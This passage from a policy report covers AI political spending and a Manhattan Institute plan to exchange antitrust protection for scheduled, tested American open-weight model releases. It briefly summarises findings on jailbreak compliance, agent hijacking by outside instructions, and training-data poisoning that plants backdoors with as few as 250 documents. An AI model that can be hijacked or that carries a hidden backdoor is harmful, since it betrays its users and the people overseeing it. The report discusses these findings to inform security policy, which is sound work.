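Both camps also put money into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Opponents of stricter rules had at least five times as much in these early commitments, which are not totals for the election.

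Both commitments came before the disputes over Fable 5 and Kimi K3 and mainly concerned duties on developers, so they are a poor guide to donors' views on open release. Andreessen Horowitz was an original signatory of the July letter, but OpenAI, Brockman's company, signed later.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for open models

*An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a paper from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes a bargain between the camps. The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. The paper would have Congress grant this "safe harbor" to laboratories that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass independent risk tests.

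The proposal starts from the popularity of Chinese models. On Hugging Face, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. On OpenRouter, a service that directs developers' requests to many different models, models from Chinese laboratories handled more than 45% of the weekly volume by April 2026. That share is probably higher than in the market as a whole, because OpenRouter's customers shop around between models. Chinese developers also released 81% of their larger models under one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of larger American models.

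The institute thinks American companies lose these users partly because their open releases are occasional and unpredictable. A start-up that builds on an American model can't know whether a successor will ever appear. A release schedule would help with that, and competition between the companies that host the models would push prices towards the cost of computing.

The security argument is mixed. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. This difference matters less than it seems, because a determined criminal can strip the safeguards from any downloaded model. CAISI also found that agents built on DeepSeek models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked, or taken over by somebody else's instructions, which is more relevant to honest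 users. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so the weakness doesn't come from openness itself. The institute suggests that China may have chosen to make its models easy to jailbreak, but spending less on safety training would have the same result.

It also warns that developers can hide harmful instructions in a model. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute found that as few as 250 poisoned training documents can create such a backdoor. The institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in a Chinese model. Publishing more American models would give cautious organisations another choice, though they would have to trust an American developer's training data instead.

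Each side would get something it has asked for. The laboratories could share information about attacks without fear of a lawsuit and, if the protection were broad enough, perhaps also agree on common safety measures. Small companies, universities and foreign users would get models that nobody could later withdraw. Testing each model before release would partly answer the objection that publication is irreversible.

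It is less certain whether suitable models exist. They would have to be good enough to attract users away from Chinese models and safe enough to publish even if someone removes their safeguards, without threatening the laboratories' intellectual property. The institute argues that a range of models meets these requirements, but that it may be narrow. If Chinese open models stay only a few months behind the frontier, an American competitor would have to be nearly as recent, and a model that recent may fail a strict test. The range is probably wider for ordinary office work and programming than for cybersecurity.

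Under the bargain, a laboratory that wants antitrust protection but would rather not publish its weights could also submit a model that it expects to fail the tests. Congress could end the protection after repeated failures, but then a laboratory might press the testers to pass a dangerous model. Paying the testers from public funds and giving the laboratories no say in choosing them would reduce that pressure.

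An antitrust exemption is risky because companies that discuss threats together can also discuss prices or release dates. Limiting the exemption to information about attacks, theft and safety failures would reduce that risk. It would also make the exemption less valuable to the laboratories, which might then decide not to publish their models in exchange for it.
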